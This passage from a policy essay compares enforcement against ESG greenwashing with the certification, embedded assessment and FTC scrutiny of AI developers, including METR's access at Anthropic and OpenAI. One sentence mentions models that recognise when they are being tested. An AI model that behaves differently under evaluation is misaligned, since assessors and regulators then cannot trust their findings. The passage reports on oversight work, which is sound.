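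The Act relies on official standards to turn phrases such as "appropriate level of accuracy" into something a provider can check. A provider that follows them is legally presumed to comply. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not create that presumption, because the EU is writing its own standards. In 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to finish them by April 2025. They missed the deadline, and in October 2025 they adopted emergency measures meant to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026.

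The 2026 amendments to the Act also postponed the rules for the listed uses by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. Without the delay, makers of biometric systems would have had no official standards to apply and would have needed an outside body to assess their systems. The Schwartz Reisman Institute had warned in 2024 that the Act depended on a certification system that was "almost ready but not running yet".

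The CE mark for high-risk AI has no track record. Experience with SFDR suggests that buyers may read it as a sign of quality, although it will usually mean that the seller checked its own work. But providers will have to keep technical documentation that authorities can demand, and the standards should leave them less discretion than fund managers had in deciding what "contributes" to sustainability.

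### Who pays the certifier

Private certifiers usually get their money from the companies they certify. *Green Gatekeepers* (Enriques, Romano and Tuch, 2024) examines why this happens and when it goes wrong among private bodies that certify environmental claims, such as carbon offsets and net-zero targets. Shoppers can judge shoes by trying them on and an espresso by drinking it, but they cannot detect the carbon footprint of either, even after using them.

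Buyers rarely pay for an assessment themselves, because each would rather read a report that somebody else bought. Suppose an honest assessment of an AI system costs 100,000 euros and would save each of 1,000 hospitals 500 euros. Together the hospitals would save 500,000 euros, but no single hospital will spend 100,000 euros to save 500. The seller pays instead, because it can spread the cost over all its sales.

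Enriques and colleagues do not think that this necessarily corrupts the result. A certificate is worth buying only if customers trust it, so a certifier that approves everything makes its own certificates worthless. This safeguard works only if customers lose something when a certificate is wrong and can find out that it is wrong. Neither condition holds well for environmental labels. A shopper who buys falsely certified coffee still gets good coffee and feels good about buying it, and the science is often too complicated for non-specialists to challenge. The researchers found that many of the 456 green certifiers they studied, across 25 industries, did not disclose the standards they followed.

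AI agents fare better on the first condition for some harms. If a certified agent leaks its buyer's customer records, the buyer suffers, will probably find out and has good reason to blame the certifier. If an agent helps a stranger commit fraud, the buyer may lose nothing. Reputation should therefore do more to keep certifiers honest about data security than about harm to the public, which is where the most serious AI risks lie. A purchasing department may also want the certificate mainly to show that it asked for one, much as some pension funds seem satisfied with a fund's globe rating.

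AIUC has drawn particular criticism because it writes the standard, runs tests, issues the certificate and sells insurance, while the customer picks the scope and the auditor. Zeltser cites Zack Korman's argument that this creates conflicts of interest at every step. Zeltser also compares the arrangement with credit rating agencies, whose clients paid for the inflated ratings that preceded the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would hurt AIUC financially.

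The strength of that reply depends on who bears the losses. According to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), AIUC earns commission on a partner insurer's policies. If the partner pays the claims, a bad certificate would hurt AIUC mainly through lost commissions or the loss of the partner, a slower and milder penalty than paying the claims itself. Critics have so far disputed the arrangement, and there is no well-known case of a certifier withdrawing an AIUC-1 or ISO/IEC 42001 certificate because a product proved unsafe.

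AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to a related plan, under which states would license private bodies that compete to certify AI developers. If developers choose among the bodies, the lenient ones will tend to win customers. The article proposes requiring liability insurance instead, so that insurers risk their own money if they misjudge the danger. That should work for ordinary accidents, but an insurer pays only up to the policy limit. With a $50 million limit, it has no more reason to prevent a $10 billion disaster than a $50 million one.

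### Certificates as legal protection

When the law rewards companies for holding a certificate, the certificate becomes more valuable and the certifier's reputation becomes a weaker check on its work. Enriques and colleagues call a certifier's power to grant such a reward a "regulatory license." For decades, the SEC let money market funds buy only bonds that one of a few approved agencies had rated highly enough. Funds needed the rating whether or not it was accurate, so agencies could sell ratings that investors had little reason to believe. The SEC removed the requirement in 2015.

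Lawmakers have proposed similar rewards for AI developers. An early version of California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, offered developers a defence against lawsuits over injury or property damage if they held a certificate from a private body designated by the state. Colorado's AI law, as legislators passed it in 2024, gave companies a defence if they had found and corrected a violation themselves and followed a recognised framework such as ISO/IEC 42001. Colorado's version is more cautious because it rewards companies for fixing a violation rather than for holding a certificate.

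There is a reasonable case for such rewards, because few developers will pay for a demanding audit that brings them nothing, and low uptake has limited the UK's strict fund labels. But under the early California text, developers would have wanted whichever certificate was easiest to get, and injured people would have borne the losses when one was issued carelessly. Much would depend on whether the state checked the certifiers adequately, which the SEC failed to do with rating agencies before 2008.

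### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, two leading developers opened their offices to outside assessors, who publish reports but do not issue certificates. The companies' announcements, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, set out these terms.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October 2026 | Mid-November 2026 |
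| Assessors | METR | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Employee-like access for six METR staff | Each works within an agreed scope |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports | Assessors publish independently |
| Company's control | Can require narrow redactions | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. METR's terms with Anthropic are still a clear improvement on the earlier review of the company's risk report, because Anthropic had the right to veto that review. OpenAI's arrangement is broader and includes four organisations with different specialities. Goodfire, for example, studies the internal workings of models, which may help in evaluating models that recognise when they are being tested.

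How much the redactions matter depends on what the companies remove, as METR's heavily redacted November assessment of Anthropic showed. In that case, METR had the right to disclose that a redaction took place. Such a right is very useful to readers, who then know to be careful with the rest.

Delaying a report can do similar damage. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 about ten weeks after METR published its evaluation of Mythos 5.1. If a company got a report delayed by three months, customers might read about a model it had already replaced.

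Anthropic likened METR's staff to the examiners that US regulators station inside large banks. METR has similar access but less authority, because it is there by Anthropic's agreement, while bank examiners work for the state and the bank cannot end the arrangement. METR took no payment for its evaluation of Mythos 5.2, which avoids the usual conflict over fees, but an assessor that depends on a company for access still has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

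METR's presence at both companies could help it compare them, if confidentiality rules allow, and would make it harder for either company to dismiss METR's methods. It also shows how few organisations can do this work. Enriques and colleagues warn that reputation disciplines certifiers less when a market has only a few, because disappointed customers have no better alternative.

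## Penalties for false sustainability and AI claims

Securities regulators, consumer protection agencies and prosecutors can fine an AI company that overstates its safety, under laws against misleading statements. METR can report the overstatement but cannot fine the company. The laws are much older than any sustainability label, and authorities enforce them by comparing what a firm told its customers with what it did, rather than by applying a threshold. They can also compel the firm to hand over internal documents that show the difference.

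### DWS and the word "every"

DWS is the asset management arm of Deutsche Bank. From January 2019, its US subsidiary had a published policy requiring research analysts to consider important ESG factors in their valuations and reports. In December 2019 it paid an investment magazine to run an interview titled "When ESG is in your DNA", in which a senior manager said that every DWS investment team used the firm's ESG rating tool to make decisions. DWS's reviewers had changed "every" to "most", but "every" appeared in print and DWS didn't notice.

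*In the Matter of DWS Investment Management Americas, Inc* (2023), an SEC order, found that some senior portfolio managers did not know about the policy or were unsure whether it applied to them. In 2018 and 2019, the ESG integration team was one employee in Frankfurt. When a larger team sampled research notes from 2020, only about 54% of the notes on shares and 21% of those on bonds mentioned ESG criteria. DWS left the policy and the interview online.

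In its *Statement following U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission Settlements*, DWS stressed that the SEC had not found that staff ignored ESG factors, only that the firm lacked procedures for documenting their use. This is a fair reading, since an analyst can consider a company's pollution without writing about it. But the SEC did not need to prove what analysts had considered, because the law it used requires only negligence, and DWS had described a process to its clients without a reliable way to know whether staff followed it.

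DWS paid a $19 million ESG penalty in September 2023. The $25 million reported in headlines included a separate anti-money-laundering case that DWS settled the same day, according to the SEC's *Deutsche Bank Subsidiary DWS to Pay $25 Million for Anti-Money Laundering Violations* (2023). The ESG penalty was about 0.027% of the roughly $70 billion in the US subsidiary's mutual funds and retail accounts, excluding those dedicated to ESG. A manager charging 0.5% a year would earn $19 million on those assets in about 20 days.

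In April 2025, Frankfurt prosecutors fined DWS another 25 million euros. They said its claims to be an ESG "leader" and to have ESG in its DNA did not match reality, according to AFP's *German asset manager DWS fined 25 mn euros for 'greenwashing'* (2025). DWS accepted the fine and admitted that its marketing had been "sometimes exuberant". Banking Dive reports that the offence was negligent.

ESG Post's *German asset manager DWS fined €25 million for greenwashing claims* dates the misleading claims from mid-2020 to the end of January 2023. Police raided DWS's offices in May 2022, so by the prosecutors' account the firm was still misleading investors eight months later. According to IPE, DWS had already set money aside for the fine, which did not affect its results for the quarter.

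### Invesco's 94%

According to the SEC (2024), Invesco's US advisory company told clients between 2020 and 2022 that 70% to 94% of its parent company's assets were "ESG integrated". The figure included index funds that did not consider ESG factors, among them a very large fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100. According to Simpson Thacher's *Adviser Settles ESG Greenwashing Violations* (2025), index funds made up about a third of the reported assets, so removing them would have reduced the 94% to a little over 60%.

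Invesco had a strong commercial motive, as its staff estimated in 2019 that clients with at least $370 billion were "at risk" of leaving. The company sped up its ESG work. Senior staff on the index side warned that counting index funds as ESG-integrated was a problem, but Invesco did not change its method. Its policies never defined "ESG integration". JD Supra's *SEC Charges Invesco Advisers for Making Misleading ESG Claims* quotes a presentation that described 94% of assets as integrating ESG "at minimum levels".

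Invesco paid $17.5 million in November 2024, without admitting or denying the findings. That is about 0.002% of the $746 billion it managed (Nicholson, *SEC Charges Invesco Advisers for Misleading Statements About ESG Integration*). The $370 billion at risk is a more useful comparison. If Invesco earned 0.1% a year on that money, the penalty equals one year's fees on $17.5 billion, or less than 5% of the total at risk. The claim would have covered the penalty if it had persuaded clients holding 5% of that money to stay for one year. If Invesco had expected only a one-in-five chance of a penalty, 1% would have been enough.

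### A bond fund that was 74% unscreened

Vanguard Investments Australia launched its Ethically Conscious bond fund in August 2018 and said in a media release, an interview and a presentation that the fund held only securities that had passed research and screening against ESG criteria. But the screening largely left out government bonds and securitised debt (bonds backed by pools of loans), and generally covered only listed companies. By February 2021, about 74% of the fund by value was unscreened, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Vanguard Investments Australia Ltd (No 2)* (2024). The fund also held bonds from at least 12 issuers that broke its criteria, including those on fossil fuels and alcohol.

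The Responsible Investment Association Australasia, a certifier, noticed the problem in the month the fund launched. Reviewing an application from Vanguard, it estimated that the screen covered only 15% to 16% of the fund and judged that the fund's documents did not accurately describe it. A Vanguard analyst replied that the figure was 48%. The figure for 2021 was about 26%, so both estimates were far off, but the association's concern was justified. Vanguard corrected the documents two and a half years later. It also stopped trading in the fund's listed units and reported itself to ASIC, the Australian markets regulator.

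In September 2024 the court ordered Vanguard to pay A$12.9 million. ASIC had asked for A$21.6 million, and Vanguard had suggested A$9 million to A$11.25 million. The judge included a 25% discount for cooperation. ASIC (2024) called the penalty the highest yet for greenwashing. It was about 12 times the A$1.03 million in revenue Vanguard earned from the fund from 2018 to 2020, when the fund ran at a loss.

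Investors did not withdraw noticeably more money after Vanguard corrected its claims, and Vanguard argued that this showed the claims had mattered little to them. The judge rejected the argument because tax and past performance affect a decision to sell but not the original decision to buy. The judge's objection is reasonable, though the weak reaction also resembles what Allcott and colleagues found when European funds changed category.

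### What the penalties changed

| | DWS, US | DWS, Germany | Invesco | Vanguard, Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims made | 2019 to 2021 | Mid-2020 to January 2023 | 2020 to 2022 | August 2018 to February 2021 |
| Penalty | $19 million | €25 million | $17.5 million | A$12.9 million |
| First claim to penalty | Nearly 5 years | Nearly 5 years | 4 to 5 years | 6 years |
| Share of assets | 0.027% of the US funds and accounts | No comparable figure | 0.002% of the adviser's assets | 1.2% of the fund, 0.01% of the firm's assets |

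Vanguard's penalty looks by far the heaviest because its false claims concerned a single fund. Measured against all the assets Vanguard managed in Australia, the penalty was proportionately smaller than DWS's US penalty. Ideally, a court would compare the penalty with the extra money the false claims brought in, but the Australian judge accepted that nobody could calculate that amount.

The best evidence of changed conduct comes from Vanguard, which created a team for fund documents, wrote rules on when staff must review them, and introduced yearly training. It also checked its other screened index funds, found an inaccurate claim about tobacco in one, and reported it to ASIC. Most of this evidence came from a Vanguard director, but ASIC did not challenge it.

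DWS added an ESG section to its research template in September 2021, nearly a year after its own sample had revealed the gap but only weeks after news broke of a US investigation. The US settlement came two years later, so the investigation may have had more effect than the penalty.

Most of these changes made the firms' statements more accurate, and there is little sign that any firm changed a fund's holdings to match its promises. Vanguard removed the false claim from its fund's documents. In a statement quoted in ESG Today's *SEC Fines Invesco $17.5 Million for Misleading ESG Investing Claims*, Invesco said it had not published a firmwide ESG figure since late 2022. Enforcement may not be the reason, because ESG had become less popular by then and other managers were removing the word from fund names.

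### False claims to use AI

The first US securities cases over AI claims also involved investment firms. In March 2024 the SEC settled with two small advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. Delphia had told clients since 2019 that its AI used their personal data to choose investments. It admitted to SEC examiners in 2021 that it had built no such system, but kept making the claim. Global Predictions had called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser and could not support the claim.

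| Firm | Claim | What US authorities said | Step taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia | AI chose investments using clients' data | The system did not exist | Settled with the SEC for $225,000, March 2024 |
| Global Predictions | First regulated AI financial adviser | It could not support the claim | Settled with the SEC for $175,000, March 2024 |
| Evolv | AI scanners detected all weapons | The scanners missed some, including a knife later used in a school stabbing | Settled with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), November 2024; some schools could cancel contracts |
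| IntelliVision | Face recognition free of racial and gender bias | It lacked the evidence | Settled with the FTC, December 2024 |
| Presto Automation | AI took drive-through orders without human staff | People helped with most orders | Settled with the SEC without a fine, January 2025 |
| Nate | AI completed online purchases | Contractors did the work by hand | SEC and criminal fraud charges against the founder, April 2025 |

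The settled cases ended without a trial, and the authorities still have to prove the charges against Nate's founder. Most of these claims were easy to check, because they concerned whether software or a person had taken the customer's order. The Evolv and IntelliVision cases are closer to safety, since customers relied on Evolv's product to find weapons and on IntelliVision's to treat people equally. None of the six cases concerns a leading developer's promises about the safety of its models.

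### The FTC and the leading developers

The FTC, which enforces US consumer protection law, is now looking at such promises. Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, reported its inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic on 30 September. The inquiry began in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

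On 14 October the FTC sent each company a civil subpoena more than 50 pages long. The agency requested marketing materials and documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). The FTC could use the marketing and incident records to make the same kind of comparison that the SEC made at DWS. On the same day, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. The lawsuit goes further than the FTC's inquiry because it makes formal accusations.

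In its latest known step, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October. It said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but gave no details (Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic was presenting its planned share sale to investors that day, and has said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design. As of early December, the FTC does not appear to have accused either company of breaking the law.

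Even if the FTC wins a case over a company's first deceptive claim, it can usually obtain only an order governing the company's future conduct. It can seek fines if the company breaks that order. The order itself could still matter a great deal, since it might require years of outside audits.

Enforcement also depends on which firms an authority chooses to pursue, whereas a compute threshold covers every developer above it, whatever the government thinks of them. Anthropic warned investors that it would probably face disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi thinks the FTC's focus on the company appears to confirm this. The evidence is thin, though, because the FTC also subpoenaed OpenAI and has said more organisations will receive demands.

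### Claims that no threshold covers

The DWS settlement mostly concerned funds without "ESG" in their names, which a rule like ESMA's 80% threshold would have missed. Invesco's 94% figure described a whole company, which no fund label covers. Laws against misleading statements apply to websites, sales proposals and magazine interviews, and to firms of any size. They also cover claims about AI models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, where a false statement might not violate SB 53.

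These laws also avoid much of the argument about what "sustainable" or "safe" means, because they hold a firm to its own statements. Suppose a developer tells customers that its bioweapon filters are always on, but its records show that they were off for some users. A regulator can prove that the statement was false without deciding how much bioweapon risk is acceptable. A developer that made no promise about filters would have made no false statement by leaving them off.

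Careful wording can have a similar effect. In its documents and on its website, Vanguard had promised only to screen securities issued by companies. ASIC argued that readers would have understood this to mean all securities, but the court rejected this argument and ordered ASIC to pay Vanguard's costs for that hearing. The judge found the broader claims in the media release, interview and presentation reckless, but not the narrower ones.

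The narrower claims were still misleading because about 6% of the fund's corporate bonds by value were unscreened. If Vanguard had written that it screened "most securities issued by companies", the claim would have been true, even though 74% of the fund was unscreened. The words "ethically conscious" might still have been a problem, because the court also held that Vanguard had misrepresented the fund's ethical character.

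The SEC had a relatively easy case against Invesco because a fund that copies the Nasdaq-100 does not consider ESG factors under any sensible definition. If Invesco had defined "ESG integration" as giving its managers access to ESG data, and had published no percentage, the SEC would have had much less to disprove. US courts often treat general boasts as puffery, meaning sales talk that no reasonable customer relies on. But Frankfurt prosecutors punished DWS for calling itself an ESG "leader" and saying ESG was part of its "DNA", so vague wording does not protect firms everywhere.

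AI developers can make promises that are just as hard to disprove. The last promise in the table resembles Anthropic's wording about pausing in cases its policy does not cover, and the other two are invented.

| Promise | What a regulator would have to find |
|---|---|
| An outside body tests every model before release | One model released without the test |
| We test our models thoroughly | Testing so poor that nobody could call it thorough |
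| We would strongly consider pausing | Records showing that nobody seriously considered it |

SB 53's duty to follow a published framework has the same weakness, because a developer can easily follow a framework that promises little. Penalties can make this worse, because a company penalized for breaking a precise promise has good reason to make the next one vaguer, and its competitors can learn from its example.

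The FTC's power over unfair practices avoids part of this problem because it doesn't depend on a promise. The agency has to show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits do not outweigh it. This could work when a chatbot harms its users. It fits much less well when a model might one day help a stranger build a weapon, because the FTC would have to show that such an injury was likely, and developers find that likelihood very hard to estimate.
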